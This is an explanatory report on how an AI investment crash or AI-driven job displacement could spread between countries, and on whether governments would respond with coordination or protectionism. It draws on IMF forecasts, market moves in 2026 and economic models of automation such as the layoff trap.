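# AI-driven economic shocks: international coordination or protectionism

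## What an AI economic shock is, and what coordination and protectionism mean

An AI economic shock is a sudden, large loss of wealth, output or jobs that comes from artificial intelligence (AI) or from investment in it. In an investment crash, the value and funding of AI companies collapse, usually because AI earns less than investors expected. In a displacement shock, AI works well enough to replace workers faster than they find other work. Either would cross borders, and governments could then agree on a joint response, or each could try to push its share of the damage onto the others. The two standard precedents are the 1930s, when many governments raised trade barriers against one another, and 2008, when the largest economies acted together.

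Officials are already discussing both shocks. In October 2026, finance ministers and central bankers met in Bangkok for the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and lends to countries in financial trouble. One IMF official there listed a fall in AI-related shares among the dangers to markets. The managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called the effect of AI on jobs "a slow moving tsunami, but a tsunami nonetheless" (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). She expects AI to affect about 40% of the world's jobs over time, including jobs it improves as well as jobs it worsens or eliminates.

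It is hard to say which precedent an AI shock would follow, because a crisis might remove the obstacles that now make agreement so difficult. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) say the obstacles are that the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation and that international institutions have little power of enforcement. They think a crisis could create a narrow opportunity for agreement, because governments would have less time to decide and opponents would have less power to block decisions. They cite the financial crisis of 2007–08, after which governments tightened the international rules on how much capital banks must hold. But they also treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning, and say a good outcome depends on preparation. Their evidence suggests that governments may not cooperate even when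 a crisis gives them the opportunity.

Conditions in 2026 give grounds for pessimism. IMF economists noted in *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) that a crash would come while governments were making more use of export controls and trade restraints, and while many had little room left to borrow. They feared that these conditions and a fall in AI valuations could make each other worse. The benefits of the boom are also concentrated in fewer countries. Kurtenbach reports that 32 countries account for 95% of world growth, compared with 54 in the IMF's April count, and that the United States and China generate more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment. A government whose country gained little from the boom may see little reason to help pay for a rescue. Elwes (2026), in *Twenty years on from the start of the financial crisis*,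 thinks things look worse than before the last crash and asks who would lead the global response this time.

### The two shocks

AI companies spend money long before they earn it back, so their share prices and loans depend on forecasts of future profit. If profit falls short, investors mark down the shares, lenders charge more or refuse to lend, and the companies cancel orders for chips and buildings. In January 2026 the IMF's economists warned that growing debt could magnify a fall in share prices, and that even a modest fall could hurt consumption, because American shares were worth 226% of the country's yearly output, against 132% in 2001. They also worried that having to replace processors often would shrink companies' margins and force them to borrow again. They estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter credit, would lower world growth by 0.4 percent relative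 to their baseline. They expected a deeper fall to reduce growth more but did not estimate by how much.

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) points out that competition could cut AI companies' markups and set off an abrupt market correction, even if AI delivers its productivity gains. If five companies sell models that customers can hardly tell apart, each undercuts the others until the price is close to the cost of running the model. Customers then get nearly all the benefit, and the investors who paid for the models get very little. So a crash shows that AI companies earn less than their valuations assumed, but the technology may still have worked.

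A displacement shock needs no disappointment at all. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, separates it from the familiar story of an AI bubble and builds a model of how it could feed on itself. One firm replaces workers with AI to save on wages, which is sensible for that firm. When many firms do it, total wages fall, and because workers spend more of each extra dollar than owners of capital do, total spending falls as well. Firms that sell less than they expected look for savings and automate further. Working against this, AI also creates new tasks that need people. Chen writes the balance as

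$$\dot{s}_L = -d\,f - \beta\pi + \rho$$

Here $s_L$ is the share of national income that goes to workers, and the dot marks its change over time. The first term is direct replacement, where $d$ is the fraction of automatable tasks that firms have automated and $f$ is the strength of substitution, which depends on how fast AI improves, what it costs and what workers earn. In the second term, $\pi$ measures how far sales fall below expectations, and $\beta$ measures how strongly firms respond by automating more. The last term, $\rho$, is the rate at which new work for people appears.

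Three outcomes are possible. If new work appears quickly enough, the workers' share holds steady or rises. If it appears more slowly, the share drops and settles at a lower level. If AI improves faster than some threshold, the loop between lost wages and lost sales drives the share towards zero unless governments step in. Chen rightly calls the exercise a stress test rather than a forecast, and acknowledges that new tasks have historically roughly made up for automated ones. The exact threshold also deserves little weight, because in the printed proof a stronger marginal effect of displacement makes the economy more stable, the reverse of what the proposition requires.

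Whether displacement becomes a shock depends on how fast it happens. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes an IMF workshop in December 2025 where about 50 economists, AI experts and IMF staff worked through two scenarios. Both assumed that AI could do a wide range of mental and manual tasks by the early 2030s. In one, regulation, public resistance and shortages of skills and infrastructure slowed its adoption. In the other, which the organisers named "runaway diffusion", firms everywhere adopted it quickly and job losses came early. Georgieva's slow tsunami could resemble either scenario. If jobs disappear slowly enough for people to change occupations, the result is a painful transition rather than a shock.

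The two shocks also hurt different people. A crash hits shareholders, lenders and the businesses that supply data centres, and the economy shrinks or grows more slowly. After a displacement shock, total output may keep rising while wages fall, so a country could have healthy growth and a jobs crisis at the same time.

### How one shock can cause the other

Displacement can cause a financial crisis through household debt. In the runaway scenario, participants at the IMF workshop expected large job losses to cause missed loan payments, which would lead to bank losses and tighter credit. Chen applies the same reasoning to two markets: private credit (loans that investment funds make outside the banking system), worth about $2.5 trillion worldwide, and American home mortgages, worth about $13 trillion. Lenders in both priced their loans assuming white-collar pay would stay steady. The exposure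 is larger than a count of jobs would suggest, because the top fifth of American earners account for between 47% and 65% of consumer spending, and many of them do office work that AI can do. Tighter credit would also reduce funding for AI companies that depend on borrowing.

The reverse path, from a crash to displacement, is less certain. A crash lowers sales across the economy, and in Chen's model firms respond to weak sales by automating faster. The data centres would remain, and their owners would have good reason to rent them out cheaply. But a crash would also cut the money available for building better models, which might slow displacement for years. Unemployment would rise after either shock, and for some months it might be hard to tell from the statistics which one had caused it. For example, an electrician who loses work because a data centre project stops has lost the job to the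 crash, not to automation, but would still be counted as unemployed.

### Coordination, protectionism and their relatives

Coordination means that governments agree to adjust their policies to one another's so that each does better than it would alone. For example, if one country taxes company profits and its neighbour does not, companies may move, but if both agree on a minimum tax, both can collect it. Joint planning is related but weaker. In October 2026, Japan's finance minister said that the Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies, would hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). Officials had not set a date, and such exercises do not commit governments to a policy, though they may make an agreement quicker to reach.

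Protectionism covers measures that favour domestic producers or workers over foreign ones. A standard example is a tariff, which is a tax on imports. A tariff on foreign shoes lets a local shoemaker charge more. Other examples are quotas, visa limits and local-content rules, which require a product to contain a certain share of domestic parts. Such measures may not address the cause of the problem. Participants at the IMF workshop thought that runaway automation would strengthen the political incentives to restrict immigration, even though automation, rather than immigration, would have caused the job losses.

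A beggar-thy-neighbour policy helps one country mainly by moving its losses to others. A government that pushes down the value of its currency makes its exports cheaper abroad, so its factories win orders that would otherwise go to neighbouring countries. Such policies overlap with protectionism, but a government can weaken its currency without imposing a tariff, and some tariffs hurt the country that imposes them as much as any other by raising prices for its own shoppers and manufacturers. The IMF's economists took a similar view in April 2026, saying that trade restrictions do little to correct imbalances between countries and can reduce output.

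Techno-nationalism is the policy of treating a technology as a national asset to build at home and deny to rivals. For example, a government might subsidise a domestic chip factory and forbid it to sell its best chips to a competing power. The motive is often military as much as economic, so evidence that the policy costs money may not change many minds.

Coordination and protectionism can coexist. Suppose a crash leaves foreign banks short of dollars. The US Federal Reserve could open a swap line, lending dollars to foreign central banks in exchange for their currencies, so that foreign banks don't have to sell American assets in a hurry. In the same month, the president could raise tariffs on imported servers to please voters in a town that makes them. Different officials make these decisions for different reasons, and neither needs the other's agreement. The answer to whether governments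 "cooperated" after a crisis may therefore be yes for finance and no for trade.

Four international bodies would be involved in any joint response:

- The G20 is a forum of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union, whose leaders and finance ministers can make joint promises but cannot bind one another.
- The IMF draws on money from its member countries, which include nearly every state, to lend to those that can no longer pay their foreign bills, normally in return for changes in policy.
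- The World Trade Organization is where governments negotiate limits on tariffs and other trade barriers and bring complaints when they think another member has broken the rules.
- The Financial Stability Board (2026) coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, together with international institutions and standard-setters.

In August 2026 the chair of the Financial Stability Board, Andrew Bailey, told G20 finance ministers that investors were borrowing more to buy shares at a time of high optimism about AI, and that this could amplify a market fall. Researchers at Chatham House suggest extending the board's crisis arrangements to financial shocks in which AI plays a part. An investment crash would fit naturally within that work, but mass layoffs would not, at least until they began to cause losses at banks.

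### Two questions that often merge

How states treat each other's economies after a shock is a separate question from whether they limit or accelerate AI. Here, limiting AI means slowing its development or use, for instance through taxes, licences or caps on developers' computing power, and accelerating it means speeding up its development or use, for instance through subsidies or lighter rules. The debate over whether to limit or accelerate AI is already well under way without a shock. *It's Déjà Vu All Over Again* (Froman, 2026) describes the uproar in September 2026 after Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the leading laboratories to pace their work on the most advanced AI.

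Whether governments support one another's economies in a crisis and whether they put tighter rules on the industry at its centre are separate questions. They can do either, both or neither. The two are easy to confuse because governments did both after the 2008 crisis, a precedent that Wilkinson and colleagues use in an argument about governing AI.

| | Limit AI | Accelerate AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Coordination** | Several countries introduce the same automation tax, a tax on replacing a worker or a task with a machine | Two governments agree to promote AI together |
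| **Protectionism** | A country requires its banks to answer customers' calls with staff at home, which shuts out foreign call centres and AI agents alike | A country subsidises its own AI companies and stops the sale of advanced chips to rivals |

People tend to forget coordinated acceleration, although a mild version already exists. In September 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom announced a Technology Prosperity Deal, which Wilkinson and colleagues cite as part of a British turn away from regulating AI and towards attracting American investment. Governments that agreed to rescue one another after a crash could easily agree to revive AI investment in the same package. Protectionist acceleration is another name for techno-nationalism. Wilkinson and colleagues see one half of it in the American AI Action Plan of July 2025, which aims to shield the industry from hard regulation.

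The table leaves out governments that act alone without harming anyone, such as one that pays for retraining. It also doesn't show that a country can accelerate AI by itself, but risks leakage if it limits AI by itself. Leakage is the part of a policy's effect that escapes abroad, as when a firm avoids an automation tax by moving the automated work to a neighbouring country. A very large economy can reduce leakage by applying its rules to everything sold in its market, but most countries cannot. The answer to the first question therefore constrains the answer to the second. If governments have fallen out over trade, those that want to limit AI will find it harder to do so together, and the limits they can still impose will tend to be protectionist.

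## How a crash in AI investment would spread between countries

An investment crash would most likely start in the United States, where the largest AI companies list their shares. It would reach other countries because they own American shares, make chips for American companies, borrow in dollars and sell goods to American households. The damage would depend mostly on how much borrowed money had gone into the boom.

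### From disappointing profits to defaults

A share is worth whatever investors will pay today for a company's future profits, so a small change in expectations can move the price a lot. Suppose a company will pay its shareholders a profit of $E$ next year, this profit then grows at a constant rate $g$, and investors want a yearly return of $r$. The value of the shares is then

$$P = \frac{E}{r-g}$$

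If investors want a 9% annual return and expect profits to grow 6% a year, they pay about 33 times next year's profit. If they lower their growth forecast to 5%, they pay only 25 times, and the shares lose a quarter of their value even though next year's profit is the same. Raising the required return from 9% to 10% instead has the same effect. AI shares can therefore fall because sales disappoint or because interest rates rise, and in autumn 2026 investors worried about both.

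Cuts in spending come next. Hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, can pay for much of their building with profits from their other businesses. Neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI chips, depend more on lenders. According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), investors had worried about the neoclouds' finances since American interest rates rose late in the summer. By 5 November the shares of two of them, CoreWeave and Nebius, had lost at least half their value in a month. A company whose shares have fallen that far raises little by selling new ones, so it has to borrow on worse terms or build less.

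Some AI companies are also one another's investors and customers. For example, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI laboratory that promises to spend the money on chips. The laboratory now has cash and the chip maker has orders, so both look healthy. If the laboratory then fails to find customers, the chip maker loses the orders and much of its investment at the same time. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes a review of 14 such deals since 2023. Investors and lenders had provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue, which depends on the companies that made the promises being able to pay.

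Borrowers default when their income no longer covers the interest and nobody will refinance their loans. Lenders normally limit their losses by seizing collateral, but this works less well with AI processors, which go out of date quickly and which many lenders would be trying to sell at once after a crash. Reuters found that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default for five years had reached a record on 5 November. This is a sign that investors were afraid, though CoreWeave may still repay all its debt.

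Banks could suffer even if they had lent little directly to AI companies. Private credit funds promise some borrowers money on demand. In a crash, many borrowers would draw that money at once as a precaution, leaving the funds with less for everyone else. Pension funds and insurers also own private credit, and Vamvakidis and Wu point out that they increasingly rely on the same asset managers, so they might all sell at the same time. In the IMF's adverse stress scenario, banks holding 22% of the world's banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, compared with 18% a year earlier. That figure reflects all losses in the scenario, not only those from AI loans, but it suggests that many banks would respond to a bad shock by lending less, including to businesses unrelated to AI.

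### Four routes abroad

Foreign investors would lose money first, because share prices fall everywhere at once. In January 2026 the IMF's economists noted that foreigners had been increasing their ownership of American shares for a decade, and thought a sharp fall could cause large losses outside the United States and reduce consumption worldwide. The Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies that includes most of the technology giants, lost roughly $2.3 trillion in value on 5 November, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). If foreigners owned a fifth of it (an illustrative figure), they lost about $460 billion that day. After such losses, a Dutch pension fund might ask workers for higher contributions, leaving them less to spend in Dutch shops.

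A crash would spread most directly through orders for chips and servers, which matter most for Taiwan and South Korea. The IMF (2026) observed in April that American technology spending had stayed strong in the last quarter of 2025, but that its effect on American output was offset because so much of the equipment came from abroad. So a cut in that spending would also reduce output abroad. If an American company cancels $100 million of server orders, of which $70 million would have gone to Asian suppliers, Asia loses more output than the United States does. The suppliers could not easily find other customers, since the United States and China account for most of the net import demand.

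The IMF's forecasts indicate which countries would lose most from a crash. It expects South Korea to grow by 3.3% in 2026 and 2.8% in 2027, helped by strong foreign demand for semiconductors (后, 2026, *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*). Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand also received better forecasts because they supply AI hardware (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). By October, expensive memory chips had begun to push up the prices of other goods in some rich countries. A crash would probably ease those prices, which would help some buyers a little.

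A shortage of dollars can develop because many banks outside the United States lend dollars they have borrowed for short periods. Suppose a Japanese bank lends $100 million to a data centre developer for seven years and funds the loan by borrowing dollars for three months at a time. If its lenders panic and refuse to renew, the bank has to sell assets quickly or buy dollars at whatever price sellers ask. The Federal Reserve can relieve the shortage through swap lines, but only in countries whose central banks have access to them.

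When the dollar rises, foreign companies and governments with dollar debts also owe more in their own currencies. The dollar might not rise after a crash that began in America. It strengthened when war broke out in the Middle East in early 2026, but had briefly come under pressure a few weeks earlier, when an investigation of the Federal Reserve's chair began. On 5 November the yield on ten-year American government bonds fell from 4.90% to 4.84%, which suggests some investors sold American shares and bought American government debt. The IMF expects a flight to safe assets to weaken emerging economies' currencies and raise their borrowing costs.

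Falling consumption would affect even countries that export no chips. American households that feel poorer buy fewer German cars and take fewer holidays in the Caribbean. In January the IMF's economists warned that economies with little exposure to technology, many of them poor or deeply in debt, would face weaker demand and more expensive foreign loans. Many of these economies are already struggling. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) describes energy importers with few links to the technology boom that already face higher import bills, weaker currencies and falling real incomes.

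### How large the damage could be

In October 2025 the IMF estimated that a mild version of such a crash would lower world growth by 0.4 percentage points, and its staff repeated the estimate in January in the *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026). That would reduce growth in 2026 from the January forecast of 3.3% to about 2.9%, a slowdown rather than a world recession. The estimate combines falling AI shares with tighter credit, so it doesn't isolate the effect of falling shares. The staff called the effect highly uncertain because it depends on how lenders and investors react.

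The IMF's October 2026 outlook still lists a reassessment of AI's profitability among the main risks, with spillovers to economies in the technology supply chain. The IMF now expects global growth of 3.1% for 2026, a weaker starting point than in January. AP's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) notes that the forecasts already assume some moderation in demand for AI. A crash would reduce demand further than the forecasts assume.

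Inflation has also risen. In January the IMF expected worldwide inflation of 3.8% in 2026, and its economists advised central banks to cut interest rates quickly if the AI boom failed. By October it had raised that forecast to 4.7%. Xinhua reports that the IMF does not expect core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, to return to 2% in the United States and the euro area until mid-2028. A crash would lower inflation by reducing demand, so central banks could still cut rates. But they might wait for proof that inflation was falling, and companies that needed to refinance in the meantime could fail.

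Two past downturns give a rough idea of the worse outcomes an AI crash could have. The Nasdaq Composite, a broad index of Nasdaq-listed shares, lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. World growth roughly halved in 2001 but stayed positive. The banking crisis of 2008 did more harm, and world output shrank in 2009. Falling share prices were not the only cause of either downturn, so an AI crash might have different effects.

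The IMF's economists estimated in January that American shares were overvalued by only about half as much as in the dot-com boom, since companies now earn more. Even so, a much smaller fall in prices than in the dot-com crash could cost shareholders as much relative to output, because the stock market has grown much faster than the economy. In 2001, American shares were worth 132% of yearly output, so halving their price would have destroyed wealth equal to 66% of output. By January 2026 they were worth 226%, so a 29% fall would do the same.

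### The share falls of autumn 2026

American share prices reached a record on 6 October 2026 and then fell in several bursts. South Korea's Kospi index lost 5.5% on 13 October, while the IMF was presenting its forecasts in Bangkok. American shares had their worst days in November.

| | 5 November | 20 November | 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −4.4% | −3.7% | −1.5% |
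| Nasdaq Composite | −5.5% | −5.3% | −2.4% |
| Philadelphia index of chip makers | −12.25% | −17.1% over the week | −6.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite compared with its October record | −11.9% | about −18% | about −12% |

The chip figure for 5 November comes from International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Nasdaq 100 Briefly Slips Into a Bear Market*, gives the weekly figure and calls that week the index's worst since 2001. South Korea's Kospi dropped 5.3% in the November sell-off described in AP's *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). Troise and Veiga (2026) report in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* that on 20 November the Kospi and Japan's Nikkei each lost more than 5% and European indexes fell sharply.

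Reporters gave several causes for the November falls. Borrowing had become expensive, which could slow the construction of data centres, and critics thought AI shares had risen too far. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and investors feared that governments would pause construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that such pauses could put around 30% of the American data centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk. The prospect of limits on AI can therefore help set off a fall in AI shares, and a government considering limits would have to weigh that.

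The fall on 4 December had more to do with individual companies. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and almost 20% below its internal target, as the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 reported in *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026). Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, confirmed it would file its quarterly accounts late because it had found serious weaknesses in its financial controls.

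By early December the fall in chip shares was still a correction rather than an investment crash. EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026) shows chip shares well above their level at the start of the year. The index passed 10,000 on 3 December, a day before the 6.4% fall that Ehsan (2026) describes in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*. Anthropic's shares fell 9.1% the day after it went public on 19 November, but had reached a record by 4 December. Investors who buy Anthropic while selling Nvidia are moving money between AI companies rather than out of the industry.

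Press coverage of the falls dealt mainly with prices and their causes, so it is unclear from these reports whether governments or central banks acted jointly. Traders do not seem to have expected an emergency rescue. On 4 December, after figures showed that American employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, traders reduced their bets that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates, but they still considered a rise possible. Central banks usually act together in more severe conditions than these.

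### Accidents caused by AI in use

AI could also damage the financial system through the way people use it, even while AI companies remained profitable. For example, many funds that rely on models trained on similar data may all sell at the same moment. Automated trading contributed to a similar sell-off on 6 May 2010, long before today's AI. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. Such a brief fall does lasting harm mainly through debt. A broker may demand more collateral from a fund within the hour and sell its shares if the fund cannot pay, leaving it without them even if prices recover by evening.

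Around the end of August 2026 Bailey, the Financial Stability Board's chair, told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability, according to Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. He also warned them about the borrowing behind AI shares, a less urgent threat by that ranking. Vamvakidis and Wu offer some evidence that the cyber threat is urgent. In more than 70% of the cases reported so far in 2026, attackers exploited a software flaw that its makers had had almost no time to repair, more than double the share in 2021. Vamvakidis and Wu expect advanced AI models to help both attackers and defenders, so the balance could still shift in defenders' favour.

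An attack on a payment system would spread differently from a crash. Healthy companies would be unable to pay their staff and suppliers, those suppliers would miss their own payments, and depositors might rush to withdraw cash from sound banks. Lower interest rates would not restart payments. The disruption could cross borders within hours if banks in several countries used the same cloud provider, and it might end just as quickly once engineers restored the system.

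### What governments would need from one another

If share prices fell but borrowers kept paying, governments would need fairly little from one another. Each central bank could cut its own interest rates. South Korea and Taiwan would want the United States not to add tariffs on chips while orders were already falling. Other exporters would want South Korea and Taiwan not to weaken their currencies to win back sales. Such restraint costs no money, but governments may find it hard to agree to when a domestic industry is shrinking.

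A credit crisis would require much more cooperation between countries. Foreign central banks would need dollars, and some emerging economies would need IMF loans because recent shocks have reduced their reserves. Supervisors would also need one another's records. For example, if an American private credit fund lent to a data centre with money from a Japanese insurer and a British bank, the supervisors in each country might see only part of the loss. If they didn't share what they knew, each would have a reason to tell its banks to bring their money home, and borrowers abroad would lose credit they could have repaid.

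After a cyberattack, governments would have to warn one another within hours, agree when to halt and reopen payments, and get help from the country where the cloud provider is based. This would require trust, which could fail if a government suspected a rival state of the attack and did not want to reveal how the attackers got in. They would probably have to work through existing bodies. Stan reports that in September the United States planned to ask the G20 not to create any new institutions for governing AI.

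Which of these situations follows a fall in share prices depends on debt. Suppose an investor buys $100 of AI shares with her own money and the price falls by 30%. She loses $30, and nobody else loses anything. If she had instead put in $20 and borrowed $80 from a bank, the same fall would leave her with shares worth $70, so she would lose her whole $20 and the bank would lose $10. If the bank had funded the loan with $8 of its own capital and $72 from depositors, its loss would exceed that capital. A careful bank would demand repayment earlier, but she would then have to sell her shares in a falling market, which would lower the price for every other investor who has borrowed.

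The dot-com crash did less harm than the crisis of 2008 because investors had bought many of the internet shares with their own savings, whereas banks had financed their mortgage investments largely with short-term loans. In the AI boom, hyperscalers have large profits to absorb losses, but the 14 circular deals involve more than two dollars of debt for every dollar of equity. Vamvakidis and Wu want regulators to limit borrowing in AI and private credit, partly by restricting how much of a bank's lending can go to these sectors and by requiring banks to hold more capital against those loans. They would prefer regulators to act before a crash, because indebted governments could do less to support their economies after one.

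## How AI job losses would spread between countries

By late 2026 AI had eliminated some jobs in rich countries, but too few to amount to a displacement shock. American unemployment was only 4.0% in November (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). That rate makes the job market look a little better than it is, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, and the labour force had shrunk by 1 million in a year. But retirement and lower immigration can also shrink a labour force, so the decline is weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs.

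Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count leaves out jobs lost when companies stop hiring or don't replace people who leave (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Goldman's broader estimate, from June, was a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. Meanwhile, construction employment linked to data centres was 319,000 above its normal trend. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and a crash would end many of them sooner.

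Employers' explanations are an unreliable guide to how many jobs are lost to AI. They cited AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026 but for only 1,265 in October. Much of the drop probably reflects which cuts companies chose to make or how they explained them, since AI did not become less capable over the summer. Chen expects hiring freezes to appear before layoffs and to be harder to detect, because they don't generate unemployment claims.

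Goldman found in August that job growth had slowed since late 2022 in the industries most exposed to AI, most clearly in Germany, Australia and the United States, as the Korean outlet Newsway reported in *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다* (2026). Call centre employment has begun to shrink, though slowly. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, but in none of the other 62 quarterly readings since 2009.

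### Why the losses could come in a recession

Companies often put off layoffs while business is good. Gita Gopinath, then the IMF's second-in-command, explained in her May 2024 speech *Crisis Amplifier?* that a profitable firm can afford to buy new machines and also keep the workers whose jobs the machines now do. When sales fall, it has to cut costs, and it lays off those workers first. She cited research by the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, who found that nearly 90% of American job losses from automation since the mid-1980s came in the first year of a recession.

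Newer work by Joseph Briggs of Goldman supports her, though his numbers are less dramatic. According to Lichtenberg (2026), *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk and machine operator, held steady in good years, dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. He also found that employment in 25 occupations disrupted by earlier technologies fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point rise in national unemployment.

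Briggs expects AI to displace up to 9% of American workers, or about 15 million people, over a decade. If those losses were spread evenly, they would come to 125,000 a month, which a healthy job market could probably absorb. If half of them came during a two-year recession, they would exceed 300,000 a month, on top of the recession's other layoffs. Whether the result is a painful transition or a displacement shock therefore depends on how concentrated the losses are.

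The evidence that firms automate during recessions comes from only a few recessions, one of which began with a pandemic, and from machines that replaced routine work. AI can also do much non-routine work, and if it becomes cheap enough, firms may not wait for a recession. But if the pattern holds, an investment crash could cause a displacement shock. A recession that began with a crash in America would reach many countries within months, and firms in all of them might then automate at once. Gopinath put the share of jobs at risk of replacement at 30% in advanced economies, 20% in emerging markets and 18% in low-income countries. She also warned that manufacturers relying on AI forecasts might misjudge an unfamiliar downturn, causing sharp swings in orders along international supply chains.

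### The layoff trap

When laid-off workers spend less, firms other than their former employer lose most of the sales. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), this leads firms to automate more than is good even for their own profits.

In the model, $N$ identical firms each decide what fraction of their tasks, $\alpha$, to hand over to AI. Automating a task saves $s$, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also removes one worker's wage, which reduces spending on the firms' products by $\ell$. The size of $\ell$ depends on the wage $w$, the fraction $\lambda$ of their income that workers spend on those products, and the fraction $\eta$ of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace:

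$$\ell = \lambda(1-\eta)w$$

Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and each further task costs more to integrate. The constant $k$ measures how quickly this cost rises. A firm keeps automating until the next task costs as much to integrate as it gains the firm. All the firms share the lost sales equally, so each one feels only $\ell/N$ of the loss it causes. If they decided together to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole of $\ell$. The two choices are therefore

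$$\alpha_{\text{alone}} = \frac{s-\ell/N}{k} \qquad\qquad \alpha_{\text{together}} = \frac{s-\ell}{k}$$

Suppose a worker costs 1 and the AI that replaces her costs 0.30, so $s = 0.70$. Workers spend half their income on the firms' products and recover 30% of lost wages, so $\ell = 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 1 = 0.35$. With $k = 1$ and ten firms, each firm acting alone automates $0.70 - 0.035 = 0.665$, or 66.5% of its tasks. If they acted together, they would automate $0.70 - 0.35 = 0.35$, or 35%.

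Owners and workers are both worse off if all ten firms automate to 66.5% than if they all stop at 35%. Compared with no automation, a firm's profit per task rises by 0.061 at 35% but by only 0.012 at 66.5%. Workers' total income falls by about 25% in the first case and 47% in the second. But a firm that stopped at 35% while its rivals carried on would do even worse, because their layoffs would reduce its sales and it would not make the same savings. The firms may therefore fail to solve the problem even if they all see it, and a promise to hold back would not help, since each firm would profit by breaking it.

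A tax on each automated task can solve the problem. The right rate is the part of the loss that falls on other firms:

$$\tau = \ell\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) = 0.35 \times 0.9 = 0.315$$

Each firm then automates $0.70 - 0.035 - 0.315 = 0.35$, which is the joint optimum. A tax on profits would not change how much a firm automates, because a firm that keeps a fixed share of its profit still does best by maximizing that profit. A universal basic income would support people's spending, but it would not make automating one more task less profitable. Retraining and wage insurance would help by raising $\eta$, and the automation tax could pay for them.

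### How far to trust the model

The result depends heavily on $\eta$. If displaced workers quickly found jobs that paid as well, $\ell$ and the right tax would both be zero. If they found better jobs, firms would automate too little and governments should subsidise automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite studies of past layoffs in which workers suffered large, lasting losses of earnings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports similar early evidence on AI from Goldman. Displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a job, and those aged 35 and over fare worst. This evidence suggests that $\eta$ is below 1 but doesn't show how far below.

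The value of $\lambda$ is less convincing, because call-centre staff do not spend half their pay on call centres' products. If they spent 5%, the right tax in the example would fall from 0.315 to about 0.03. The large effect makes sense only if the "sector" is most of the economy, so that laid-off workers are customers of other firms in it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recognise that layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others, and think a single-sector model therefore understates the harm. But their numbers are illustrations rather than estimates, so they are not a sound basis for setting a tax rate.

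The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. If they spent half, the share of tasks each firm automates would fall only from 66.5% to 63.6%. Falling wages would discourage some automation but would not close the gap. More productive AI would widen it, because each firm would also automate to take customers from the others.

A more serious objection is that part of the measured loss is a fall in prices, which benefits anyone who still has money to spend. Firms in the basic model produce the same quantity however much they automate, and when spending falls, prices fall until everything sells. The model also has no central bank, and a real one could respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates. Participants in the IMF's December 2025 workshop advised against blunt taxes on robots. Gopinath said only that she was not calling for a special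 tax on AI. She wanted governments to reconsider existing tax breaks that favour automation, which she said exist in countries including Germany, the United States and Singapore.

Data could eventually settle some of this. Cheaper production normally raises profits, so falling profits during mass layoffs would be good evidence for the trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas advise looking in industries with many competing firms, because a monopolist would bear the whole loss from its layoffs and so would limit them. They accept that too few workers have been displaced so far for such a test.

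### When automation moves abroad

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model a closed economy. They acknowledge that a tax in one country could push automation offshore, which they say strengthens the case for multilateral coordination or border adjustment, as in carbon policy. They do not work out either option, but their formulas show why a government might not act alone.

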